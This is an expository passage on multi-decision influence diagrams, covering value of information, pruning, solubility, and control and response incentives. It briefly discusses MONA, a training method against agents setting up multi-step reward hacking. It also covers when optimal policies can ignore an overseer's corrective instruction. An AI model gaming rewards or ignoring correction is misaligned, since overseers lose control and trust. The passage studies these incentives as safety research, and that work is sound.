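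Suppose the coin lands on 1 and the hidden bits are 0 and 1. If D copies the coin, the message is 1 and the hint shows that bit 1 is 1. D' then names bit 1, states the value 1 and earns both rewards. The same policy earns both rewards for every outcome of the coin and the bits, so the agent's expected utility is 2, the maximum.

Now remove the link X → D. The message can no longer depend on the coin, so they match with probability one half, whether D is constant or random. D' still sees the coin, the message and the hint. Its expected utility depends on which bit it names:

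| | Names the bit that matches the coin | Names the other bit |
|---|---|---|
| Message matches the coin | 2 | 0.5 |
| Message differs from the coin | 1.5 | 1 |

If the message matches the coin, D' knows the value of the bit it needs to name. If they differ, it knows the value of the wrong bit. It should still name the bit that matches the coin, which earns the first payment for certain, and guess the value, which earns the second half the time. The best expected utility without the link is therefore

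½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75.

Observing the coin at D is worth 2 − 1.75 = 0.25. Carey and colleagues don't calculate this figure because they only have to show that the maximum of 2 is unattainable without the observation. To always earn both payments, an agent must always name the bit it knows, which is the one the message picked out, and that bit must match the coin. The message must therefore always match the coin, which is impossible if the coin isn't observed at D.

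Van Merwijk and colleagues solve their own version of this example by starting with D', and they conclude that it should always pass on what it receives. That conclusion is not quite right when the two payments are equal, as the bottom row of the table shows. If the second payment were 3, passing on the message would be best in every case. Naming the known bit would earn 3 when the message was wrong, compared with 2.5 for naming the other bit and guessing. The best expected utility would be 4 with the link and 3.5 without it, so observing the coin would be worth 0.5, as in the original coin game.

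Using exclusive-or again, with B as a single bit, H = M ⊕ B, and a second payment for stating B correctly, would not give the agent a reason to send any particular message at D. D' would need the message to work out B, but it could compute B = M ⊕ H from any value of M, name the coin from its own observation, and collect both payments. The agent would therefore have a reason to use the message at D', but not to repeat it there. In the two-bit version, the position that D' names reveals which message it received, so the utility can compare that message with the coin.

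### Where the proof needs solubility

This model works only if D cannot tell D' about the hidden bits in some other way. Suppose we add the information link B → D and remove X → D. The agent can then use this code:

| Hidden bits (bit 0, bit 1) | Message | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each pair of hidden bits produces a different combination of message and hint, so the agent can work out both bits at D'. It then names the bit that matches the coin, states that bit's value correctly and earns 2, even though it does not see the coin at D. X no longer has any value at D in this model.

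This graph is not soluble. The best rule at D' depends on the rule at D, because interpreting the message requires knowing the code. In graphical terms, the path from the policy node of D through D and B to U is open at D', since D' observes a descendant of the collider D but does not observe B.

The exclusive-or construction fails if a collider on the info path is an earlier decision that can reveal the answer, but the same reasoning rules this case out. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that in a soluble graph, no collider on the info path can be another decision, and no observation path can contain one. Otherwise, that decision's policy node would have an open path to the utility, even given everything D observes. Other decisions can lie only on the control path or on the last stretch of the info path, which runs forward to the utility. They all come after D, and each can be rewarded for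 passing on what it receives.

### Trees of systems

In larger graphs, giving one decision an incentive to repeat a message may require giving other decisions incentives too. Van Merwijk and colleagues define a system as the control path, info path and observation paths for one information link. They start with a system for the link under test. Whenever one of its paths enters another decision, they choose another system for the information link through which it enters, and they do the same for the paths of each new system. The result is a tree of systems with the original at its root.

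In the two-decision example, the root system is for the link X → D. Its control path enters D' through the link M → D', so the tree has a second system for that link. The second system has info path M → H ← B → U and control path D' → U. These paths don't enter any other decision, so the tree is complete.

The process ends because there are finitely many decisions and each new system belongs to a later decision than the one before it. The chosen links must also remain after pruning, since otherwise a decision on the path might have no system of its own. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore build the tree in the minimal reduction, where every information link is requisite.

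The tree can be much larger than the graph. Suppose three decisions form a chain, each sending a message to the next, and every control path follows the chain. The root system's control path enters the second and third decisions, so each of those decisions needs a system. The second decision's control path also enters the third decision, which therefore needs another system. Including the root system, that makes four systems for three decisions, and a chain of n decisions would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ systems. This doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires some finite model to exist.

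Each system has its own reward. If the info path runs forward from the observation to the utility, the utility depends on whether the decision matches the observation. Otherwise the system uses hidden bits, as in the example, one for each value the decision might have to report. An info path with several colliders has several hidden strings of bits. The first collider reveals one bit of the first string, and each later collider reveals the bitwise exclusive-or of two neighbouring strings.

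For example, let the hidden strings be 01 and 11, again numbering the bits from 0, and let the message be 0. The first collider reveals bit 0 of the first string, which is 0. The second reveals the exclusive-or of the two strings, which is 10. The agent can work out that bit 0 of the second string is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. It has no information about bit 1 of the first string, so bit 1 of the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the utility rewards correctly giving the position and value of any bit in the second string, the agent can be sure only of the answer "position 0, value 1", which repeats the message as its position.

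The agent earns every payment in the tree if each decision passes on its assigned observation, and no other policy guarantees them all. This follows by induction, starting with the systems that have no systems below them. Each decision in those systems can be sure of its payment only by passing on its observation. Given that they all do so, the same is true of the decisions one level up, and so on to the root. At the root, D has to report X, but without the link X → D, its other observations leave both values of X equally likely. The agent then cannot guarantee the maximum, so X has positive value of information.

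The published proof in van Merwijk and colleagues' appendix differs only in assuming that a decision always loses its own payment if it does anything other than its assigned task. In fact, a guess about a hidden bit is right half the time, and the table above shows that guessing can sometimes be the better choice. The theorem still holds because such a guess falls short of the guaranteed maximum.

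### Copying nodes and merging them again

A single node may lie on several paths and have a different role on each. In the two-decision example, U has to compare the position given by D' with the coin, and the stated value with the hidden bits. Van Merwijk and colleagues make a separate copy of the node for each role, build the model on the enlarged graph, and then merge the copies.

After merging, a utility node's value is the sum of its copies' values, and any other node's value is the list of its copies' values. In the example, U splits into U₁, the utility from naming the right position, and U₂, the utility from stating the right value. Merging them gives back U = U₁ + U₂.

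Merging must not change what the agent can achieve. To guarantee this, the map from the enlarged graph to the original has to satisfy four conditions, and van Merwijk and colleagues call a map that does so an ID homomorphism:

- It sends chance nodes to chance nodes, decisions to decisions and utilities to utilities.
- Every arrow in the enlarged graph corresponds to an arrow in the original, or joins two copies of the same node.
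- If a decision in the original graph observes a node, every copy of that decision observes every copy of that node.
- If a decision has several copies, an arrow joins each pair of them.

The last two conditions concern what the agent knows. Suppose a driver chooses a route and a speed as one decision, and we split it into two. If both decisions have the driver's original observations, and the second also observes the first, the driver has the same policies as before. Any joint choice of route and speed, including a random one, can be made by choosing the route first and then the speed, knowing the route. If the second decision could not observe the first, the driver might no longer be able to randomise over matching pairs of route and speed.

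These conditions ensure that every policy on one graph corresponds to exactly one policy on the other, with the same expected utility, and that the enlarged graph is soluble if the original is. Most importantly, they preserve positive value. If one copy of X is valuable to one copy of D in the enlarged graph, removing the link between them lowers the best attainable utility, and removing the links between all the other copies of X and D cannot raise it. Removing all these links is equivalent to removing X → D after merging, so X is valuable to D in the original graph.

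The construction changes the original graph in three steps, the first of which makes the copies. When an info path begins with an arrow into the observation (X ← …), the second step adds a copy of X so that the path begins X → copy ← … instead. The original X can then act as the message and its copy as the hint. In van Merwijk and colleagues' own version of the two-decision example, one observation is both message and hint, and its value is a pair of the message and the bit the message picks out.

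The third step deletes arrows that none of the systems use, except information links. A model can specify that a chance or utility node does not depend on one of its parents, so deleting such an arrow gives a special case of the original graph. Information links are kept because the agent chooses its own decision rules. A model therefore cannot specify that a decision does not depend on something the agent observes.

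### Cases the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only to observations of chance events. A link from an earlier decision can survive pruning even though remembering that decision has no value in any model, for example when the agent can settle both choices in advance. Soundness still holds for these links, so if one is pruned, remembering the decision has no value in any model.

The graph must also be soluble with the link under test in place. If adding a link makes the graph insoluble, there are three possibilities:

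1. If pruning deletes the link, the observation has no value, because soundness does not depend on solubility. The link T → D₃ in the previous section was a case of this kind.
2. If the link survives and the control, info and observation paths can all avoid the other decisions, some model makes the observation valuable. This is how the breeder's monthly tests qualify, although his diagram is insoluble.
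3. If the link survives but every choice of paths runs through another decision, the theorem gives no answer.

Even in a soluble graph, the theorem applies to one link at a time, and its proof builds a separate model for each link that survives pruning. The agent can give up all the pruned links together without loss, but the surviving links need not all be valuable in the same model.

Van Merwijk and colleagues added the test to PyCID, an open-source Python library for influence diagrams, which could previously apply it only to diagrams with one decision. They also used the test to show that an agent acting over several time steps can have reason to observe a human's suggestions.

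## When an earlier decision carries information to a later one

The theorem for soluble diagrams does not cover insoluble graphs or links from earlier decisions. A small game from Carey and colleagues has both. A fair coin Z lands on 0 or 1. The agent sees Z when it chooses D, which is also 0 or 1. When it chooses D', it sees D but has forgotten Z. The utility U is 1 if D' matches Z and 0 otherwise, so the arrows are Z → D → D' → U and Z → U.

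The agent can earn 1 by copying the coin at D and then copying D at D'. If it could not see D when choosing D', it would have to guess and would earn 0.5 on average. Remembering the earlier decision is therefore worth 0.5. In this game D affects the utility only through D', so D is useful only for passing the coin's result to the later decision.

How the agent should read the note depends on how it wrote it.

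| Rule at D | Best rule at D' | Best expected utility | Value of D at D' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the coin | Copy D | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose the opposite of the coin | Choose the opposite of D | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | Any | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choose at random | Any | 0.5 | 0 |

The diagram is insoluble because neither order of the decisions passes the policy-node test. In the order D, D', the path Π → D ← Z → U from the policy node of D is open at D', since the agent knows D but not Z. In the order D', D, the path Π' → D' → U is open at D.

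D' responds to D under every optimal policy, because each one uses a code from the first two rows. In Carey's terms, this is an A-optimal response incentive. It isn't A-pre-optimal, because it disappears when the rule at D ignores the coin.

### Stuck at one half

Let a be the amount by which the coin changes the agent's choice at D, measured as P(D = 1 | Z = 1) − P(D = 1 | Z = 0). Let b be the same measure for how D changes the choice at D'. The expected utility is then

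½ + ½ab.

If both rules are constant, a and b are both 0 and the agent earns 0.5. Changing only the rule at D does not raise this, because D' ignores D, and neither does changing only the rule at D', because D carries no information. The two constant rules are therefore a local maximum, although the agent could earn 1 by changing both.

In the combination lock, a random start let the agent avoid this kind of trap. Here a uniformly random policy also has a = b = 0, so it is a local maximum too. An agent that updates one rule at a time and keeps its current rule when there is a tie will stay at this policy. Breaking ties at random would help, since two of the four deterministic rules at D' make D' depend on D. Once it does, the best reply at D is to send the coin's value in the matching code.

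A slight initial dependence of D on the coin is also enough. If the agent initially copies the coin 60% of the time at D, then a = 0.2, and copying D at D' earns 0.6. The next update at D raises the 0.6 to 1. If the agent instead starts by choosing the opposite 60% of the time, it ends up with the opposite code, which is equally good.

The value of the note also depends on how many options D has. Suppose the agent has to name the suit of a card, and D still has two options. The agent can use D to record whether the suit is red or black and then guess between two suits. It would be right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time without the note. If D had four options, the agent could record the suit exactly.

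Writing the note may reduce the agent's utility if D has effects of its own. In the coin game, suppose that choosing 1 at D reduces utility by c. Under either code, the agent chooses 1 half the time, so its expected utility is 1 − c/2 if it uses a code and 0.5 if it always chooses 0 at D and guesses. Remembering D is worth 0.5 − c/2 if c is below 1, and nothing otherwise. An agent that could see the coin at D' would always choose 0 at D.

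### Adding and removing the links from the coin

If we delete the link Z → D, the agent no longer sees the coin. The diagram is then soluble in the order D, D', and D is nonrequisite at D' because it is connected to the utility only through D'.

Testing whether the coin is worth observing at D requires putting the link back. This makes the diagram insoluble, so the theorem for soluble diagrams can't be used to assess the link. The single-decision construction doesn't settle the question either, because the only control path from D runs through D'. Yet in the game above, seeing the coin at D is worth 0.5. The restored link also makes D requisite at D', through the path D ← Z → U, so the agent now has a reason to remember its first decision when making the second.

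Adding a third link, Z → D', gives the graph perfect recall. The agent then knows the coin at D' and no longer needs to infer it from its earlier choice. That choice provides no further information about the utility, so pruning deletes D → D'. D then has no effect on the utility, so pruning deletes Z → D as well.

### Past choices that the agent can work out

A link from an earlier decision can also be requisite but worthless. This happens in the coin game when the agent chooses the coin's side at D and calls it at D', because the agent can fix both choices in advance.

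The test fails to detect this because d-separation treats an unobserved decision as if it might be random. *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2020) corrects for this, using the fact that some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under a deterministic policy, anyone who knows the policy and a decision's observations can work out the choice. To find the variables implied by a known set K:

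1. Start with K.
2. Add every decision whose observations are all in the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing to add.

The result, written ⌈K⌉, replaces K in the d-separation test. A decision with no observations is implied even by the empty set, so D counts as known at D' in the version where the agent chooses the coin. D then blocks its own path to the utility, so the revised test correctly rules out any value.

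Implied decisions can also make chance observations redundant. Suppose the agent sees the weather and chooses a route, and later sees the weather again along with a receipt that shows the route. The ordinary test keeps the receipt because the route may affect the utility. But the weather implies the route, so the agent can work out the route without the receipt.

In the signalling game, the coin implies D, but the agent has forgotten the coin when it reaches D'. Its observations at D' therefore don't imply D, and the note keeps its value. Lee and Bareinboim prove that an agent never needs to observe its earlier decisions if it may observe whatever it saw when it made them. This is consistent with the signalling game, where the agent could do without D if it could see the coin again. With limited memory, it may not be able to.

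### Dropping several observations at once

Pruning removes one link at a time, and sometimes it keeps two links that are each requisite only because the other is present. Suppose that D and D' both observe a fair coin C, neither decision observes the other, and the coin affects the utility U only through these decisions. Pruning deletes neither link, because C → D is requisite due to the path C → D' → U, and C → D' is requisite due to the path C → D → U.

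Neither link has any value, however. If a policy has an expected utility of 0.9 after heads and 0.7 after tails, it averages 0.8. The agent could get 0.9 every time by acting as if the coin had landed heads. The same argument applies to any policy, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The agent can therefore always replace such a coin with a constant without lowering its expected utility. Lee and Bareinboim call this fixing the variable.

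The film star in Milch and Koller's example could also use the same observation at two decisions. The observation was valuable there because a robot was trying to predict the star's choices. That reason doesn't apply to an agent with no opponent, which has no need to be unpredictable.

The agent can also fix a variable differently for different values of the observations it keeps. Suppose that both decisions observe a weather forecast and a newspaper's garbled summary of it. The summary adds no information about the weather, but its misprints could still coordinate the two decisions. Let V(f, s) be the expected utility of a policy after forecast f and summary s. The policy's overall expected utility is

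Σ P(f) P(s | f) V(f, s) ≤ Σ P(f) max over s of V(f, s),

where the first sum runs over forecasts and summaries and the second over forecasts alone. For each forecast, the agent can act as if the newspaper had printed the summary after which its policy does best. It doesn't need to read the newspaper.

The following story has the same structure as one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples and requires several such steps. On Monday an agent tosses a coin and then picks a venue for Tuesday. A note records the result of the toss and the venue, but rain may smudge it. On Tuesday the agent has forgotten Monday, but it sees the weather and the note and picks a means of transport. The utility depends on the venue, the transport and the weather.

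Neither the coin nor the note has any value in any model on this graph, although all three chance observations are requisite. The coin could affect the utility through the note and the transport, the note is evidence about the venue, and the weather matters directly. The graph is also insoluble, because the agent does not see the venue directly on Tuesday. However, the agent can ignore the coin and always act as if it had landed heads. The venue is then always the same, so the agent can plan for it without reading the note, by acting as if the note had the most useful value for the weather it observes.

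### Lee and Bareinboim's criterion

The general criterion starts from a graph in which every decision can affect the utility and every observation is requisite. The analyst chooses some target decisions, some chance observations that those decisions will keep, and a set of variables to drop. The dropped set has to include all the other observations at the target decisions, except any that are target decisions themselves. It may also include variables that no target decision observes. The analyst then looks for an ordering of all these variables that satisfies three conditions:

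1. Given the target decisions and the kept observations, the policy nodes of the target decisions are d-separated from the utility.
2. Each kept observation is d-separated from the policy nodes of earlier target decisions and from earlier dropped variables, given the target decisions and kept observations that come before it.
3. Each target decision comes after all its parents and before all its descendants.

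"Earlier" and "before" refer to the chosen ordering. In the first two conditions, implied decisions count as known. The full version also lets the analyst fix some hidden random inputs, which must satisfy the second condition too.

Carey and colleagues call a choice that meets these conditions LB-factorizable, after Lee and Bareinboim, because the formula for expected utility then splits into two factors. The first gives the payoff and the kept observations for each combination of target decisions, and does not involve the dropped variables. The second describes how the dropped variables arise and how the decisions depend on them.

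The second factor is where the agent fixes variables. For each target decision, the analyst starts with the observations that decision keeps and adds to them step by step. The analyst adds a decision if the set implies it, and a dropped variable if its probability depends only on members of the set and any hidden inputs that the agent fixes. If the final set includes everything the target decision originally observed, the agent can reconstruct a suitable value for each dropped observation. If this works for every target decision, removing all the links from dropped variables to those decisions does not change the best attainable utility.

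In the venue example, the target decisions are the venue and the transport. The analyst keeps the weather and drops the coin and the note. The ordering coin, weather, venue, note, transport satisfies the three conditions. The analyst keeps no observations for the venue, so its set starts empty. The coin joins the set because its probability depends on no other variable, and it is all that the agent originally saw when choosing the venue. The set for the transport starts with the weather. The coin joins for the same reason as before, the coin implies the venue, and the note then joins because its probability depends only on the weather, the coin and the venue.

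In the signalling game, the criterion's first condition is not met. To drop the observation of D at D', the analyst takes D' as the target and keeps nothing. The path Π' → D' ← D ← Z → U is open given D', because D is neither known nor implied. This is correct, because remembering D can be valuable. In the version where the agent chooses the coin, the empty set implies D, so D blocks the path and the criterion proves the observation worthless.

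Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use these ideas to speed up learning. They simulate an environment with two variables that the agent may control and 15 choices of what to control and what to observe. An agent that tried all 15 earned on average 1,135 fewer units of reward over the run than the best policy would have. An agent that skipped choices with a redundant decision or observation earned 195 fewer.

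### A partial converse

The criterion is sound, and it can rule out some observations that pruning cannot. But nobody has proved that it is complete.

Carey and colleagues prove that value is possible for a class of graphs where the first of the three conditions fails throughout. Their theorem assumes that a graph with one utility node has the following properties:

- Every decision has a directed path to the utility.
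- Every observation is requisite by the single-decision test.
- For every information link W → D, the policy node of D is d-connected to the utility given all the decisions and their observations, with W left out. If W is itself a decision, anything observed only at W is left out too. Implied decisions again count as known.

The conclusion is that, for every information link in the graph, some model makes the observation valuable. (A sentence introducing the theorem describes such graphs as "incompatible with materiality", but the theorem proves the opposite.)

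The theorem covers both links in the signalling game. For D → D', the known set contains only D' because the coin is observed only at D. The path through D and the coin is open. For Z → D, the known set contains D and D', and the path Π → D ← Z → U is open.

The third assumption applies to every link in the graph, even if the analyst is interested in only one. The proof has to make it useful for later decisions to pass information on, as in the construction for soluble diagrams, and those decisions need informative observations of their own.

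This assumption excludes some simple cases. Suppose a traveller sees morning clouds and decides whether to take an umbrella. Later the traveller sees whether it is raining, remembers the umbrella decision, and chooses a route. The clouds affect comfort only through the rain. Seeing them is useful for the umbrella decision, and the graph is soluble, so the earlier theorem implies that the observation can have value. But the third assumption fails because the known set includes the rain, which blocks the only path from the clouds to the utility. The new theorem therefore covers some insoluble graphs but does not replace the theorem for soluble ones.

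### Choosing a path that starts behind the decision

When the observation is an earlier decision, the info path used in the proof must be chosen carefully. If the signalling game had an extra arrow D → U, D could also affect the utility directly, and there would be two possible info paths from D to the utility.

The first path is the arrow D → U. A model built on it might give the agent a utility of 1 if D' matches D. The agent can get this by choosing 0 both times, so remembering D has no value in that model. The second path is D ← Z → U, which gives the original signalling game, where remembering D is worth 0.5. Both models have the same graph, so the graph admits positive value for remembering D, but only the second path leads to a proof of this.

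Carey and colleagues show that their assumptions always provide a path of the second kind. Each earlier decision that the agent observes was itself made with knowledge of a chance event that the other known variables do not reveal. The info path can start with the arrow from that event into the decision, in which case the decision has to vary with something the agent cannot work out later.

### Limiting what a decision can pass on

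In an insoluble graph, an earlier decision can give away the answer that the agent is supposed to work out at a later one, so the proof needs a different construction. Consider this graph:

- A coin Z and a hidden variable B both have arrows to a hint H.
- The agent sees the coin and the hint at D.
- At D', it sees the coin and D, but not the hint.
- The utility depends on B and D'.

The exclusive-or construction does not make the coin valuable at D' here, because the agent can work out B at D and pass on the answer.

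Carey and colleagues prevent this by giving D only two options, too few to encode the answer. As in the construction for soluble diagrams, B consists of two fair bits, at positions 0 and 1, and the hint reveals the bit at the position the coin selects. At D', the agent names a position and states the bit there, and the utility is 1 if that bit is correct.

If the agent can see the coin at D', it copies the hint at D. At D' it then knows the position from the coin and the bit from D, so its utility is 1. If it can't see the coin at D', it receives a single bit and cannot always tell which position the bit came from. One optimal policy is to always report on position 0. The agent sees that bit at D and passes it on when the coin is 0, but has to guess it when the coin is 1. This gives an expected utility of 0.75, so observing the coin at D' adds 0.25. If D had four options, it could carry both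 the position and the bit, and observing the coin at D' would again have no value.

This works because the model specifies how many options each decision has, even though the agent chooses the decision rule. In the general proof, a chance node at the start of the control path generates a string of k random bits, which the agent must carry to the utility to be certain of every reward. Observations outside the control path carry at most one bit for each path that runs through them, so a large enough k ensures that they cannot replace the observation under test.

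The last step is a counting argument. Suppose the remaining observations can take only 100 combinations of values, while the decision has to transmit any of 128 strings. A deterministic rule can produce at most 100 different outputs, so it must get some strings wrong. Each string has a positive probability, so the agent cannot reach the maximum utility, even by randomising.

When the info path has several colliders, the hidden strings must grow quickly, because each string needs a position for every possible value of the one before it. If the first has 3 bits, the second needs 2³ = 8 and the third needs 2⁸ = 256. If the agent reports a wrong position or bit, some other set of hidden strings would have produced the same observations but made the report false, so the agent loses some utility with positive probability.

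### Two obstacles to a full proof

The theorem covers only the first factorisation condition. A proof that the whole criterion is complete would also have to cover graphs where the second and third conditions cannot be met together, or where the agent cannot fix the dropped variables. Carey and colleagues prove that when the factorisation fails for a link, suitable control and info paths exist, though they may end at another observation instead of the utility. It is difficult to build a model on those paths that prevents the agent from recovering the missing observation some other way.

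One obstacle is that other observations may reveal it. In one of their examples, the agent sees a coin Z and two hidden bits at D. At D' it sees the coin, its choice at D, and a variable N that depends on the coin. As before, it names a position at D' and states the bit there. The utility has two parts:

- 10 if the stated bit is correct.
- 1 if the named position equals N.

The second payment gives the agent a reason to name the position the coin indicates. Without it, the agent could always use position 0 and ignore the coin. But if N is an exact copy of the coin, the agent can read the coin's value from N at D' and needs no link from the coin itself.

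Hiding the coin solves this case. D has only two options, so it cannot carry both the coin's position and a bit. N differs from the coin 1% of the time. With the coin visible at D', the agent names the coin's position and states the bit it passed on at D. It always gets the 10 and gets the 1 with probability 0.99, so its expected utility is 10.99.

Without the coin at D', the agent's best policy is to name the position given by N. When N is wrong, the bit from D belongs to the other position and is correct only half the time. Under this policy, the first payment averages 9.95 and the second is certain, for a total of 10.95. Always using position 0 would make the first payment certain but win the second only half the time, for a total of 10.5. The coin is therefore worth 0.04 at D', which shows that it can have value on this graph.

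The other obstacle is that further decisions can undo the concealment. Carey and colleagues add two decisions that are meant to carry the value of N to the utility, and the agent can also see both at D'. The agent can choose any value for one and set the other to the exclusive-or of that value and the coin. At D' it takes the exclusive-or of the two and recovers the coin exactly. This policy earns the maximum of 11 without a link from the coin to D'. Making N noisier would not prevent this, because the agent adds the coin's value after the noise.

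A different model might still make the coin valuable on the larger graph, so this failure does not prove the coin worthless there. If no model does, and Lee and Bareinboim's criterion cannot prove the coin worthless, the graph would show that the criterion is incomplete. Carey and colleagues left the question open in 2024. In June 2026, Bareinboim and colleagues still described finding a complete test for redundant decisions and observations as an open problem.

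## Control and response incentives that run through other decisions

The criterion for an instrumental control incentive is a directed path from a decision D through a variable X to a utility. If the agent makes several decisions, another of them may lie on that path, and its decision rule determines whether D's influence reaches the utility. Take the chain D → X → D' → U, where both decisions are 0 or 1, X copies D, and U equals D'. If D' is treated as a chance node, the diagram meets the single-decision criterion and so admits a control incentive on X. But the agent doesn't need to observe X when it chooses D', because 1 is the best choice whatever the value of X.

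| Rule at D' | Best choice at D | Best expected utility | Control incentive on X at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | Either | 1 | No |
| Copy X | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Choose the opposite of X | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Always choose 0 | Either | 0 | No |

Each of the first three rules is part of an optimal policy, so the incentive is present under some optimal policies but not all. In Carey's terms, it is E-optimal but not A-optimal.

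### A tighter test for control

Carey's method for ruling out incentives keeps every link into the other decisions, so it cannot account for the possibility that D' may ignore X. Pruning accounts for this by removing nonrequisite links. In the chain, D' blocks the only path from X to U, so X → D' is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction omits it. This suggests a sharper test: if the minimal reduction has no directed path from D through X to a utility, D has no A-optimal control incentive on X in any model on the graph.

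Neither Carey nor van Merwijk and colleagues state this test, but it follows from the definitions and a known result about pruning:

1. Pruning does not lower the best attainable utility. Some policy that uses only the surviving links is therefore optimal in the original problem.
2. Under that policy, an effect can travel only along surviving arrows. If no directed path runs from D through X to a utility, either D cannot change X or X cannot change any utility.
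3. Setting X to the value it would have had under another choice at D then leaves the utility unchanged, for every setting of the random inputs.
4. This optimal policy lacks the incentive, so the incentive does not hold under all optimal policies.

The diagram need not be soluble, since the first step holds for any limited-memory diagram.

Some control paths avoid all the other decisions, so no later decision rule can block them. A model can give every other decision a single option and let each node on such a path copy its predecessor, so the graph admits an A-optimal incentive.

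Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the single-decision criterion to an agent that takes many actions in *MONA*. Their training method is meant to stop an agent from using several steps to set up a way of earning reward that its designers would not want. It scores each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and leaves out the rewards that actually follow. They conclude that an action has a control incentive on the state and rewards of its own step but not on later ones, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it also has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

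The conclusion that there is no incentive holds whatever the agent does at later steps, because later states have no path to the quantity that the action is trained to maximise. The conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning does create an incentive doesn't depend on later actions either, because each reward depends directly on the state. But this second conclusion is worded too strongly, since the graph shows only that such an incentive is possible.

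### Observations that never occur

Pruning does not rule out the E-optimal incentive in the chain. Suppose the agent chooses 0 at D, and its rule at D' is to choose 1 after X = 0 and 0 after X = 1. The second half of that rule is a mistake, but X = 1 never occurs, so the policy still achieves a utility of 1 and is optimal. With this rule fixed at D', the agent has to choose 0 at D, and setting X to the value it would have had under D = 1 lowers the utility from 1 to 0. The incentive therefore exists only because of the mistaken response to X = 1.

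The positive-probability requirement in the 2020 definition by Carey, Langlois and colleagues does not help here, because it concerns what the agent observes at D, and in the chain the agent observes nothing at D. The mistake is in the choice that would be made at D' after a value of X that occurs only in the counterfactual.

A stricter standard for D' does help. Nilsson and Lauritzen call a decision rule an optimum policy if it is a best reply to every set of rules at the other decisions. Copying X fails because if D chose 0, the agent would do better to choose 1 at D'. Choosing the opposite of X fails in the same way when D chooses 1. Only "always choose 1" passes, and under that rule the agent has no reason to use D to control X. The agent can find such a rule, as in backward induction, by working out its best reply to random choices at D.

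Noise in the environment can have the same effect. If X copies D only nine times in ten, both values of X occur whatever the agent does at D. Copying X then earns at most 0.9, while always choosing 1 earns 1. Every optimal policy therefore chooses 1 whichever value X takes, so the E-optimal incentive disappears.

Randomising the earlier choices is not always enough, because some combinations of observations cannot occur under any policy. Suppose D' also observes D, and X is again an exact copy of D. At D', the agent chooses 1 if D and X agree and 0 if they differ. Since they always agree, this rule is optimal whatever the agent does at D. But a control incentive is defined by changing X while D stays the same, which makes them differ and lowers the utility to 0. D therefore has a control incentive on X under this policy. To exclude it, the agent would have to choose well even after observations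 that only an outside intervention could produce.

Leaving out unreached observations can also hide a real incentive. Suppose an agent first decides whether to accept a sure payment of 1. If it declines, it can set a switch, and the right setting pays 0.8. Every optimal policy accepts the payment, after which the switch has no effect, so the agent never has an incentive to control it under these policies. An agent that declined the payment by accident would have that incentive. Carey's weakest version, the E-pre-optimal one, counts this case because it considers policies that sometimes decline.

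### When the later decision has to use what it sees

A control incentive can also run through another decision under every optimal policy. Suppose B is a hidden fair bit. At D, the agent can switch on a sensor, whose reading X equals B if the sensor is on and is blank otherwise. At D', the agent sees X, remembers whether it switched the sensor on, and must state the value of B. The utility is 1 if the answer is correct.

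The only directed path from D through X to the utility is D → X → D' → U. This time pruning does not remove X → D', because X is evidence about B, which affects the utility. Every optimal policy switches the sensor on and reports the reading, which earns a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had with the sensor off, the reading would be blank, and any answer the agent gave would be right half the time. D therefore has an A-optimal control incentive on X.

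In the chain, the agent could get the payoff at D' without X. In the sensor problem, the agent needs the reading to do well at D', and it can get the reading only by acting at D.

### Responses that arrive through an earlier decision

A decision can respond to a variable that it observes only through an earlier decision. Suppose D observes a fair coin Z, D' observes D but not the coin, and the utility is 1 if the two decisions match. To test for a response incentive on Z at D', Carey's method turns D into a chance node. The test then admits the incentive, because D is a requisite observation (it affects the utility) and Z → D → D' is a directed path from the coin.

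The full minimal reduction deletes Z → D, because once the agent has chosen D, the coin carries no further information about the utility. This leaves no directed path from Z to D'. As with control, some optimal policy uses only the remaining links, and under that policy an intervention on the coin cannot affect D'. In this game, for example, the agent can choose 0 both times. So if the minimal reduction has no directed path from a variable to a decision, the decision has no A-optimal response incentive on that variable.

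The E-optimal incentive remains. If the agent copies the coin at D, its only best rule at D' is to copy D, so D' changes with the coin. Requiring good choices after unreached observations removed the incentive in the chain, but it doesn't here, because both values of D occur and copying D is the best reply to every rule at D. The incentive exists because copying the coin at D is exactly as good as ignoring it. Any small penalty for looking at the coin would break this tie, and then no optimal policy would respond to the coin.

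In the signalling game, by contrast, the path from the coin to D' remains after pruning, and D' responds to the coin under every optimal policy.

Both decisions have to be checked, even when the later one needs its observation. Suppose the agent in the sensor problem also sees the weather Z at D, and the weather is independent of B. Losing the reading at D' would lower expected utility from 1 to 0.5, so the path Z → D → X → D' ends in a valuable observation. But the agent should switch the sensor on in any weather, and pruning deletes Z → D.

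This affects a safety condition from Carey and colleagues. They note that if Z is a corrective instruction from a human overseer, some optimal policies ignore it unless a path from Z to the decision ends in a material observation, one whose loss would lower the best attainable utility. The sensor problem has such a path, but an optimal policy can still ignore Z. An instruction that has to pass through several of the agent's decisions must be useful at the first as well as the last.

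### Value of control with several decisions

With several decisions, the natural definition of value of control lets the agent choose all its decision rules again once it can choose the function that determines X. The single-decision test, which checks whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility, is still sound, and the proof by Everitt and colleagues needs only one change. The proof relies on an optimal policy that uses only the links left after pruning, in a model where X has a new function. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a policy exists for one decision, but with several decisions this step needs the more general result that pruning preserves the best attainable utility. The other steps hold for any number of decisions, and none requires solubility. However, the test must use the full minimal reduction, which involves pruning at all the decisions.

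In the sensor problem, suppose switching the sensor on reduces the agent's utility by c. Without control of X, the agent can switch the sensor on and get 1 − c, or guess and get 0.5. If it could choose X's function, it would make the reading equal B even with the sensor off, and get 1.

| Cost of the sensor | Best utility without control of X | Value of control of X | A-optimal control incentive on X at D |
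|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

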